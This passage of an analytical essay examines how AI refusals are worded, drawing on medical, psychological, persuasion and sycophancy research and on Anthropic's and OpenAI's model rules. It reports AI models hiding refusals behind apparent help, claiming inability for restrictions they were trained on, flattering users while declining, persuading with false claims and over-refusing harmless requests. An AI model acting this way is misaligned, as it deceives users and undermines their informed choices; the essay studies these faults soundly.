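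The most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. They were also 26% more likely to die at any given time during the follow-up, after the researchers adjusted for age, income, insurance, illness, earlier use of health care and other differences. When they left out people who rated their health as poor and had three or more chronic diseases, the figure rose to 44%.

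Fenton and colleagues suggest that unnecessary treatment might explain why more satisfied patients were more likely to die, but they had no record of what patients requested or whether doctors agreed. Sicker people may also depend more on their doctors and so feel more grateful to them. The researchers point out that the most satisfied patients reported better health on average, and that removing the sickest people strengthened the link between satisfaction and death. Neither point rules out illness that the survey failed to capture. Only 1,396 people died, and plausible values for the increase in the risk of death ranged from 5% to 53%.

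Other researchers later separated deaths that good medical care might have prevented from those it could not. Satisfaction predicted only the unpreventable deaths, which suggests that the link reflected differences between patients more than harm from their care. More than half of the respondents also changed satisfaction groups within a year, so one year's score was a poor guide to a patient's later satisfaction.

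In contrast, *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014), a literature review, found that better patient experiences were associated with closer adherence to treatment, better clinical outcomes and better safety in hospitals. Much of that literature is also correlational. A well-run hospital may both treat its patients politely and give them the right drugs, so ratings could track good care even if politeness didn't cause it.

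The mortality study is therefore weak evidence that pleasing patients harms them. It is better evidence that satisfaction doesn't necessarily reflect benefit, since the people who rated their doctors highest did not outlive the rest. The ratings also covered a whole year of care, and refusals were at most a small part of it. A developer couldn't use the 26% figure, or the review's more favourable findings, to predict how better-rated refusals would affect users.

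### How a doctor's manner could affect health

Randomized trials are a better test of whether a clinician's manner itself affects health, and they suggest that it has a small effect. In 2014, a meta-analysis led by John Kelley pooled trials of ways to improve the relationship between clinicians and patients, and found that health outcomes improved by about a tenth of a standard deviation on average. Another, led by Jeremy Howick in 2018, found that empathic communication brought small improvements, particularly in pain. Patients report their own pain, so those who feel well treated might describe the same pain more favourably, but a kind manner could also plausibly relieve the pain itself.

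Observational studies suggest larger effects. In 2024, John Licciardone and colleagues reported that people with chronic low back pain who rated their doctor very empathic had less pain and disability over the following year than those who rated theirs only slightly empathic. But the patients rated both the doctor and their own pain. Someone whose back is improving may well think more kindly of the doctor, and a cheerful person may give better answers to both questions. The randomized trials avoid most of this problem, which is probably one reason their effects are smaller.

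A considerate manner could improve health in at least three ways. The simplest is by reducing distress, which is a benefit in itself and can make pain easier to bear. A considerate refusal could do this even if the person gets nothing else.

A doctor's manner can also affect what patients disclose. Someone who doesn't feel judged is more likely to mention the drinking, the missed tablets or the real reason for wanting a scan, and the doctor can then treat the right problem. Several doctors whom Xu and colleagues interviewed recommended asking why a patient wants a drug before trying to talk them out of it. A refusal that invites the person to explain could also bring out useful information. If the man says he shared a cloud account with his father, there may be an easier way to get the photographs than a court order, but a soothing message that ends the conversation would give him no chance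 to mention the account.

The third route is adherence. Fenton and colleagues note that satisfied patients are more loyal to their doctors and follow their recommendations more closely. One of the Chinese doctors feared that an annoyed patient would choose someone else to manage his chronic disease. For a patient who needs blood pressure tablets every day, staying on good terms with the doctor after a refusal can matter far more than the refusal itself.

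Adherence improves health only when the advice is good. The trust that leads a patient to keep taking useful tablets would also lead him to go without a scan he needed if his doctor kindly but wrongly refused it. The trials of low-value tests largely avoid this problem because the researchers chose requests that doctors ought to refuse, but chatbot developers can't avoid it so easily because models also refuse requests by mistake.

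## Do reasons and apologies win acceptance when they carry no information?

The Chinese doctor who told patients a drug was out of stock had to invent an excuse, but a model might win acceptance without inventing anything. It could tell the man with his father's phone, "I can't help with that because it's something I'm unable to assist with." This is an empty explanation, a sentence with the form of a reason that doesn't tell him why the model declined. If people accept empty explanations as readily as true reasons, training on their ratings won't favor the true ones.

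### The photocopier experiment

The belief that empty reasons work comes largely from a photocopier experiment at a New York university. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had an experimenter approach 120 people who were about to start copying and ask to go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

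| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people grant small favours out of habit, responding to the familiar pattern of a request followed by a reason, and only consider what the reason says when the favour is large.

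The groups were very small. Only five more people agreed to the small favour after an empty reason than after none, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The researchers got a statistically significant result by combining the empty and real reasons in their test. For large favours, the advantage of the real reason fell just short of significance. One of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis.

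Other works had cited the experiment 1,514 times by 2024, often without scepticism, according to the blog post *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). The blogger searched for replications and found Folkes (1985), *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, which reports three further studies at copying machines. The results suggest that people listened to the reason. In one study, they agreed less often when the reason was within the requester's control, such as not wanting to wait, than when it wasn't, such as feeling ill. The other two studies didn't reproduce the original pattern.

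Accepting a refusal can also mean giving up more than granting a favour does. The person at the copier loses a minute or two, but the man who accepts a refusal may lose his father's photographs. If the 1978 pattern does hold, people would accept empty explanations for refusals of minor requests but not of important ones.

### Empty explanations from software

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used it to plan a diet for a mother who wanted to lose weight. The app told one group how it used details such as age and weight, gave another group empty explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and gave the third no explanation. On almost every question about trust,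 the median rating was higher with either kind of explanation than with none, and people found the empty explanations about as adequate as the real ones.

The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. This is a rare case where an empty explanation may have changed people's choices as well as their ratings. But with groups of ten, a gap of four to zero would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The explanation also wasn't entirely empty. It promised the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and that promise may have persuaded people more than the reason did.

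Other experiments with software found the opposite. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with predictions from an AI system. Fewer people followed the system when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that weak explanations led people to underestimate a system's accuracy in an image-recognition task. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports that even genuine, full explanations of a system's behaviour lowered trust compared with no explanation, possibly because they were too long or complicated. An empty explanation may be harmless in a diet app but irritating to someone who is trying to work out whether the system is right.

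With language models, the effect of explanations on trust seems to depend on how researchers collect ratings. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people trusted a model's answers about equally whatever kind of explanation came with them. When people ranked several answers side by side, they trusted explained answers more, and false explanations lowered their trust. Raters might therefore penalise false reasons more when they compare refusals side by side than when they rate them one at a time. This would require them to recognise that a reason is false, which someone reading a refusal usually can't do.

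Developers who use a language model as the judge may have the same problem. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models write explanations of electricity forecasts, then used the same models as stand-ins for human readers. The explanations didn't make these judges more accurate on any of five tasks, but did make them more confident. A control with uninformative text indicated that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. No people took part, so the experiment can't show how users would react, but Lukassen and colleagues cite 2025 research in which users found empty explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

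Neither these experiments nor the earlier ones on chatbots' refusals compared a refusal that gave an empty explanation with one that gave a true reason.

### Fair treatment and rejected applicants

People accept an unwelcome decision more readily when they believe the decision-maker followed a fair procedure and treated them with respect. Psychologists call this the fair-process effect. It may arise because people often can't tell whether a decision was correct, so they judge it by how the decision-maker treated them, which they can see. Respect also suggests that others value them, which makes the loss easier to bear.

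The effect doesn't require any real influence over the decision. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set students a goal for a work task. Students who could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal thought the procedure fairer than those who couldn't give one at all, and so did students who could give it only afterwards. A chatbot might benefit in the same way if it asked the man about his situation and then gave the refusal it would have given anyway.

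Research on explanations and fairness at work goes back to the early 1980s, according to a review by Bobocel and Zdaniuk, and much of the relevant evidence concerns job applicants. An applicant, like a user whose request a model has declined, wants something that someone else controls and rarely sees all the reasons for the decision. *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 samples totaling 3,481 people. Explanations made the hiring process seem fairer and improved applicants' opinion of the employer. The effect on perceived fairness was larger in real settings than in the laboratory, and larger for personality tests than for tests of cognitive ability.

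Explanations also made applicants more motivated during ability tests and raised their scores. But an explanation can raise a test score only if it comes before the applicant finishes the test. An explanation given with a rejection comes too late, so this result offers little support for explaining refusals. A closer parallel would be telling users in advance what a model won't do, so that they can ask for something it will do.

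Much of the other research on applicants measures only their perceptions. Ployhart, Ryan and Bennett (1999), in *Explanations for selection decisions*, separated how informative an explanation was from how sensitively the employer worded it. Their first study measured how fair the process seemed to students and what the students thought of themselves and of the organization. McCarthy, Bauer and colleagues (2017), in *Using Pre-Test Explanations to Improve Test-Taker Reactions*, found in a sample of 269 working adults that explanations before a test made people feel better informed, more respected and more reassured. A white paper from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) warns that candidates who find a procedure invasive may withdraw, especially if they have other offers, but it describes the effects on their later work as theorized. Some researchers in the field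 have asked whether applicants' reactions matter as much as the literature assumes.

Better evidence on behaviour comes from outside hiring. *To justify or excuse?* (2003) combined 54 samples and found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Explanations helped more after bad outcomes than good ones, which is encouraging for refusals that give reasons.

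The same analysis found that excuses worked better than justifications. People give an excuse when they attribute a decision to something beyond their control, and a justification when they take responsibility for the decision and argue that it was right. For a language model, "I'm not able to do that" is an excuse and "I won't do that, because it could help a thief" is a justification. Chatbot Arena voters also preferred refusals on technical grounds to refusals on ethical ones. A model trained to win acceptance might therefore learn to say it can't do things that it has only been trained not to do.

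Critics have long worried that an organization can make people feel fairly treated without treating them fairly. An employer could use a biased test, explain it courteously and still be rated as fair by the people it wrongly rejected. Eiband and colleagues quote the researcher Adrian Weller, who had the same concern about software and feared that a company might "provide an empty explanation as a psychological tool to soothe users". In Lind's experiment, the students who spoke too late to affect the goal were responding to this kind of procedure. Their ratings accurately recorded how they felt, but not whether anyone had considered their opinion.

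### Apologies

An apology contains even less information about a decision than an empty reason, and it may not soothe people either. In *When Saying Sorry May Not Help*, Freedman, Burgoon and colleagues (2017) asked 1,096 people to write a good rejection, for example to a colleague who wanted to join a lunch group or a roommate who wanted to live together again next year. About 39% of the rejections included an apology. Raters who imagined receiving them thought the apologetic ones would hurt more, by about a third of a standard deviation. However, the writers chose whether to apologise, so the apologetic rejections may also have differed in other ways.

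In a face-to-face experiment, a student working with the researchers told each participant, "No. I don't want to work with you," and sometimes added "I'm sorry." Participants then decided how much hot sauce the student would have to eat, a task psychologists use to measure aggression. They knew the student disliked spicy food. Participants served an average of 5.8 grams after an apology and 3.2 grams without one. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the averages were 9.1 grams with an apology and 5.8 grams without one. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the difference was significant when the two experiments were combined.

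Participants who heard an apology didn't report feeling significantly more hurt. Freedman and colleagues plausibly argue that people are reluctant to admit to hurt feelings, but the extra hot sauce participants gave the person who rejected them might equally reflect irritation at an apology that seemed insincere. The experiments are better evidence that apologies made people behave more aggressively than that they made the rejection more painful.

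Freedman and colleagues then showed people a video of someone telling a flatmate they didn't want to live together again, and analysed 426 responses. Viewers who saw a version with an apology thought the rejected flatmate would feel more obliged to express forgiveness, but no more likely to feel it. *Softening the Blow of Social Exclusion* offers the explanation that apologies pressure people to forgive before they are ready, because the polite answer is something like "that's okay". If users respond to chatbots in the same way, they may rate an apologetic refusal well partly out of politeness. People presumably feel less obliged to be polite to a chatbot than to a flatmate, and a refused request usually hurts less than personal rejection, so both the pressure to forgive and the resentment may be weaker.

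Freedman and colleagues also cite research finding that rejection letters with a pleasant opening upset applicants more, because the bad news came as a surprise. The sympathetic refusal similarly puts condolences before the bad news.

People prefer some chatbot apologies to others, at least after mistakes. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot gave a confusing booking time, invented a citation or offered career advice based on a gender stereotype. Participants chose between a brief "I'm sorry", an apology that explained the error and one that acknowledged its effect on the user. Overall, they liked the explanation best and the brief apology least. For the stereotyped advice, they preferred the acknowledgement, and some felt that the explanation, which mentioned biased training data, shifted the blame. They had no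 clear preference for the invented citation.

These results don't transfer easily to refusals. The chatbot corrected its mistake after each apology, and the user in the story said she was satisfied. A refusal leaves the user without what they asked for, and a model that was right to decline has no mistake to apologise for. Participants also only chose between apologies written for someone else, so the study can't show whether an apology changes what people do.

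### How persuasive current models are

Most of the experiments on empty reasons used fixed sentences, but a language model can argue. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. On questions of UK policy, the models moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than champion debaters.

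The models also changed how much people donated. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

The models' advantage in changing opinions seems to come from how much information they supply. Conversations with more checkable claims moved opinions further, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones. People hardly noticed false claims, since the share of them barely correlated with people's sense that the other party had made things up. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

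A refusal of three or four sentences gives a model much less room to persuade than a typical 14-minute conversation does. But a model rewarded for acceptance could lengthen its refusals with claims about risks, laws and policies, and users would struggle to pick out the false ones. If a user argued back, the model would have more opportunity to persuade them.

Many users might not argue with a refusal at all. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought its position was fixed. A user who gives up after a refusal for the same reason would count as having accepted it, even if the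 model's explanation had no effect on them.

Falsehoods can also earn better ratings than the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. People rated the models that promoted the theories as more informative and collaborative than those that debunked them, and trusted AI more afterward. Instructing the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories. A similar rule for refusals would stop a model from inventing reasons, though the model could still choose true ones selectively.

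Changing an opinion doesn't reliably change behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask UK adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Supplying information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. In the other experiment, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signing across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Fifteen is too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a reason people find convincing still may not stop them from rephrasing a request or trying another model.

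Persuasion can also have little effect when it isn't the focus of the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. A stated reason for a refusal probably has an effect between these two, because the user sees it at once but came for something else.

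When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new donation decision. This fading would matter less for refusals, because a refusal needs to persuade someone only for as long as they might have pursued the request. The experiments show that models could probably talk people into accepting a refusal, but none of them tested one, so they don't show that models do this now.

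### Which parts of a refusal change what people do

The table separates evidence on whether people think a decision is fair from evidence on what they do next, because the two often differ.

| Part of the refusal | How people judge the decision | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| True reason | Explanations usually make decisions seem fairer | At work, explanations increase cooperation and reduce retaliation and withdrawal |
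| Empty reason | Sometimes wins as much trust as a real one, sometimes less than silence | More people granted a small favour in 1978, but later studies didn't reproduce the pattern |
| Sympathy | Respectful treatment makes a decision seem fairer | No experiment here isolated its effect |
| Apology | People feel obliged to forgive but don't feel more forgiving | Slightly more aggression after a personal rejection |
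| Alternative | Generally appreciated in refusals by chatbots | Gives people somewhere else to go, but nobody has measured how often they go there |

The case for a true reason is weaker than the table suggests, because the workplace studies mostly tested whether an explanation was present or seemed adequate, and a believable lie would probably have produced much the same results. But people can also act on a true reason. For example, a man who knows that the model can't distinguish him from a thief can look for someone who can check his identity.

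Suggesting an alternative can change what people do without changing their opinion of the refusal. The man might think the model was wrong to turn him down, give it a low rating, and still write to the phone's maker.

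## When is a well-received refusal sycophantic or manipulative?

A person can also rate a refusal highly and then do nothing. The man might thank the model for its condolences and never contact the phone's maker. Whether the model was sycophantic depends on how sycophancy is defined, which researchers disagree about.

### What counts as sycophancy

Most research treats sycophancy as agreement with a user's false beliefs. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that 44 dealt with models openly endorsing a user's factual or logical errors. In a typical experiment, the user states something false or challenges a correct answer, and the researchers check whether the model gives way.

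That kind of experiment needs a stated belief and a known right answer. A request is neither true nor false, so this definition covers few refusals. It would apply if the man wrote that phone makers never help relatives and the model sadly agreed while declining his request.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much. Face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A model can overprotect it by affirming the user, or by avoiding anything that would correct them or impose on them. The definition is meant to also cover personal advice, where there is often no right answer.

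The ELEPHANT test measures five behaviours: emotional validation, moral endorsement, indirect language, acceptance of the user's framing, and indirect action, which means suggesting ways to cope that leave the situation as it is. Eight models offered emotional validation in 76% of their answers to requests for personal advice, compared with 22% of answers written by people. The models suggested indirect action in 53% of cases and people in 17%.

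A model can do all of these things without granting the user's request, so a refusal can be sycophantic. The sympathetic refusal validates the man's grief and then suggests that he be kind to himself, which is a clear case of indirect action. The hidden refusal uses indirect language.

It is hard to decide how much protection is too much. Cheng, Yu and colleagues use people's answers as a baseline but don't treat them as correct. Those people seldom offered comfort, so almost any condolence looks excessive by comparison, even one that a friend would think normal after a death.

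Researchers who use different definitions of sycophancy can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that measures whether models give way to factual challenges, and as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. They sort uses of the word by whether the model defers to the user's opinions or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so explicitly or implicitly.

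They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Explicit praise and validation of the user averaged 1.15. Behaviours that defer to or comfort the user implicitly, through tone or omission, averaged 0.14, close to neutral. The researchers disagreed widely in their ratings, even though 94% considered sycophancy a significant problem.

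A gently worded refusal belongs mostly with the implicit behaviours, which experts hardly regard as sycophantic. Researchers have also studied these behaviours least, with only five of the 70 papers covering implicit comforting and one covering implicit deference to the user's abilities. None of the 24 behaviours involved declining a request, so the survey doesn't show how experts would judge a hidden refusal.

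Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) try to separate sycophancy from ordinary good manners in a position paper, *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They call a response sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

- The user expresses a belief, preference or view of themselves, openly or by implication.
- The model moves towards it.
- The move comes at the expense of accuracy, independent reasoning or a correction that the user needed.

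To check the last condition, they ask whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective advisor would have said something materially different. Warmth and appropriate empathy aren't sycophantic on their own.

The hidden refusal seems to meet all three conditions. The man assumes that the model will tell him how to get in, the model acts as if it is doing so, and an honest advisor would have told him that it wasn't.

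The sympathetic refusal is harder to classify. An honest advisor would have mentioned the phone's maker, but the bare refusal also leaves that out, and it contains no flattery. The omission is sycophantic only if sympathy replaced the information, for example because training rewarded condolences but not telling the user where to get help. Nobody could establish that from a single response.

Some American legislators define sycophancy by its effects instead. Ye and colleagues quote a California bill, SB 1119, that covers behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". The hidden refusal fits this description well, because a user who doesn't know the model has refused can't choose to look for help elsewhere. But as Ye and colleagues note, applying such a law requires knowing which behaviours have these effects, and the bill doesn't specify them.

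### Can a refusal be sycophantic at all?

The obvious objection is that refusing is the opposite of sycophancy. A sycophant gives people what they want, whereas a model that refuses puts a rule or a judgement ahead of the user's wishes and usually gets a lower rating for it. If even a refusal can count as sycophantic, the word may mean little more than politeness.

This is a good argument about the decision to refuse. But besides getting what they asked for, people like to hear that they are perceptive or that their complaint is fair, and a model can tell them so while refusing the request.

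In one example from *The Granularity Gap*, Keough's (2026) audit of eight variants of Google's Gemini, a user wanted to claim 90% of their house as a home office and asked the model to validate this protest. Gemini replied that it could "absolutely validate the spirit of your protest" and credited the user with highlighting a clash between modern work and rigid tax rules. Keough describes this as validation followed by refusal. The audit recorded the response as a refusal because the model stopped short of endorsing the claim, but the human score for sycophancy was 5 out of 5. A user who reads such an answer might well conclude that the claim is worth trying.

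It is unclear how often this happens. In the audit of 8,830 responses, 1,658 (19%) counted as refusals and scored at least 3 out of 5 for sycophancy. But many of the prompts asked only for praise or agreement, so there was nothing harmful to refuse. In one, a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and asked the model to call it a breakthrough. The model did, but the audit still recorded a refusal. Prompts that sought praise, approval of a lifestyle choice or agreement with faulty logic produced 1,109 of the 1,658 responses, so at most 549 came from requests for help with something harmful.

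The scores are also uncertain. The main judge was one of the Gemini models under audit. The human check covered only 73 responses, and four of the five raters were Keough and three family members. The home-office answer shows that a model can flatter someone while declining, but the audit doesn't reliably measure how often this happens.

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested whether making a model less sycophantic also makes it refuse more harmful requests, as it should if flattery and refusal were opposites. The researchers trained three Qwen3.5 models on sycophantic answers and, in some runs, boosted an internal feature linked to sycophancy during training. Because the boost supplied some of the sycophancy, the models learned less of it and were less sycophantic once the researchers removed the boost.

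Refusals of 296 plainly harmful requests didn't follow the same pattern. In the largest model, sycophancy was 53.5 percentage points lower than after ordinary training on the same answers, while the refusal rate was only 1.7 points higher. In the smallest, sycophancy was 43 points lower, but the refusal rate was also 7.1 points lower. When the researchers suppressed the feature during training instead, all three models became much more sycophantic, but their refusal rates changed little.

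Sycophancy mattered more when users applied pressure. Wang and colleagues added a line to each harmful request that used praise, trust, dependence or disappointment to urge the model to comply. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers lowered the models' refusal rate on these requests by 8 to 28 percentage points. Selected models trained with the boost recovered much of this loss, and the largest model recovered about 95% of it.

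So the objection is partly right, since eagerness to please can make a model abandon a refusal when the user pushes. But a model can become far more flattering while still refusing direct requests, so a steady refusal rate isn't evidence that a model isn't sycophantic. Wang and colleagues measured sycophancy on a separate set of prompts, so their results don't show whether the refusals themselves became more flattering.

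### Four tests for a refusal

Manipulation is a different fault from sycophancy. The doctor who told a patient that a drip would age his blood vessels manipulated him without flattering him. People usually think of manipulation as intentional, which makes the idea hard to apply to a language model. Training can favour a wording because it left raters content, even if nobody meant to mislead them.

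We can avoid the problem of intent by asking four questions about the wording, how the developer arrived at it and what the person can do with it. The table shows the answers for the refusals the man might read.

| Test | Plain | Bare | Sympathetic | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the stated reason true, and the actual one? | Yes, if the risk of theft is why the model declines | It gives no reason | Doubtful, because "this isn't something I can do" suggests inability | It gives no reason and implies that none is needed |
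| Can he tell what the model withheld? | Yes | Mostly | Partly, though he may think nobody can recover the photographs | No |
| Would he still accept the refusal if he knew how the developer chose its wording? | Probably | Probably | It depends on the developer's purpose | No |
| Does the wording help him act? | Yes | No | No | No, and it may waste his time |

A refusal can give a true reason that isn't the actual one. The passcode instructions would work on a stolen phone no matter who asked for them, but if the developer had banned the subject only to avoid lawsuits, the man still wouldn't know why the model refused. A model's account of its own reasons may be unreliable, so the developer's written policy is probably the best check on a stated reason.

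A refusal can be honest without giving a reason. Explaining exactly what triggered it can help someone get round it, and a model that openly withholds its reasons deceives nobody. An empty explanation is more misleading than none, because the person may believe they have received a reason.

**What the model withheld.** The hidden refusal fails here, as does the vague partial compliance that participants rated highly. Either would pass if the model added one sentence, such as "I've left out how to get past the passcode." The model can usually admit a gap without revealing anything dangerous, because it needn't describe the missing material in detail.

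**How the developer chose the wording.** This test bears most directly on manipulation. The man accepts the hidden refusal only because he doesn't know it is a refusal, so he would stop accepting it as soon as he found out. Suppose instead that he accepts the plain refusal and then learns that the developer tried ten phrasings and kept the best-rated one. He might find this off-putting, but his reasons for accepting the refusal would be as good as before, because the instructions would still work on a stolen phone and the phone's maker would still have a support team.

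A bereaved user might accept a sympathetic refusal if he learned that the developer thought bereaved people deserve condolences, but he would probably feel differently if he learned the developer had found that condolences reduce complaints.

The comparison has to be between the same person's reactions before and after they learn about the wording. A thief may object to any refusal, so his objection wouldn't show that the wording was manipulative. The rating studies didn't include this question, and the answers in the table are guesses.

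**Helping the person act.** This test concerns benefit more than honesty. The bare refusal deceives nobody but doesn't help the man. Any alternative offered must also be safe to give to the wrong person. Referring him to the phone's maker is reasonably safe, since a thief is unlikely to have the father's death certificate.

Adding the results up into a score would be a mistake, because a response that hides the fact that it is a refusal is deceptive however many useful tips it contains. An open refusal that offers no help at least lets the reader know to look elsewhere.

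### What developers' rules require

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. According to the guidance that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude doesn't have to give its reasons for declining all or part of a task, but it should be open that it isn't helping. If it does help, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic considers it deceptive to give a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do.

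The hidden refusal would break these rules, unlike the bare one. Anthropic's broader standard of honesty, as Mowshowitz describes it in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, also includes being truthful, non-deceptive and non-manipulative. An invented reason would clearly violate that standard. An empty explanation is less clear-cut, because every word of it may be true.

Anthropic's guidance also includes a test similar to asking how the developer chose the wording. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would be uneasy about revealing, Anthropic considers that a warning sign of manipulation. Anthropic also lists unrequested lecturing and moralising among the faults of an over-cautious model.

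OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model does as well as what it knows.

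A model that silently left out part of an answer would seem to fall short of that. This matters for OpenAI because its models don't always choose between answering and refusing. The version of the Spec OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier refers to categories of request calling for "refusal or safe completion", and a safe completion may deliberately omit details. Honesty alone doesn't settle whether a model may keep its reasons private, a point Anthropic addresses explicitly.

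Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also dropped most of the Spec's rules on style. This probably leaves more of a refusal's tone, including how much it moralises, to the model's judgement and to whatever its training rewarded.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage of the new Spec that bears on manipulation. OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person really wants. OpenAI instead wants GPT to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and to help them reflect without deciding for them. The passage is about following people's instructions, but applied to refusals, it would favour wording that the user would still accept after learning more.

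In May 2026, before this revision, Ye and colleagues judged that neither company clearly addressed implicit sycophancy such as hedging, selective framing and omission. Anthropic's rule against passing off weaker answers covers one kind of omission, but under honesty rather than sycophancy. A developer could therefore test a model thoroughly for flattery and agreement and still miss its hidden refusals, which can occur without either.

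### The case for kindness

A kind refusal, like a doctor's considerate manner, can relieve distress, which is worthwhile even if nothing else changes. A person who asks about self-harm and comes away less ashamed is better off, so a high approval rating may reflect a real benefit.

The problem with the sympathetic refusal is what it leaves out and misstates. Adding "I'm so sorry about your father" to the start of the plain refusal would hardly change the answers to the four tests, and the man would get gentler treatment along with the directions. Taken literally, the sentence may overstate what a language model feels, but most people would read it as a courtesy. "I wish I could help you reach them" is harder to defend because it presents a choice as an inability, and Anthropic asks Claude to avoid even white lies.

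Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI for removing passages about kindness and loving humanity from the Spec as if they were matters of style. OpenAI kept care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, as one of its five values. But he has a point about refusals, because their tone may affect whether someone seeks help again.

Blunt refusals aren't necessarily honest either. The bare refusal hides its reason completely. A curt "That's illegal" would be false wherever the law allows an heir to open the phone. In the study of creative writers, the harshest refusals accused people of laziness without good evidence. Some raters might still mistake a harsh tone for candour, and a model trained on their ratings could learn to sound severe without giving better reasons.

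## How can refusal wording be trained and tested without rewarding persuasion?

Developers can replace raters' overall impressions with narrower scores, such as one for each feature they want in a refusal, or one for how much a response helps without causing harm. Human taste still affects these scores, though usually at an earlier stage. The studies that introduced the main methods didn't measure what happened to the people refused, so finding out would take a separate trial.

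### Scoring listed features

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method that OpenAI developed for controlling both when a model refuses and how. They broke the ideal response into short statements that are either true or false, for example that it contains a brief apology or that it criticises the user. A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true of a given response. The total reward for response y to request x is

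r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y)

Here r is the score from an ordinary reward model, trained only on which answers people found more helpful. Each φ is a number derived from the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 requests. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response that gave the harmful content. They fitted the weights so that the total reward was highest for the ideal response.

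The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained on human ratings of safety. The model trained on rules avoided both forbidden content and refusals of harmless requests 97% of the time. The model trained on ratings avoided forbidden content 100% of the time and refusals of harmless requests 85% of the time. An earlier version of the ratings-trained model had refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because its training data contained too few needless refusals that raters had marked low.

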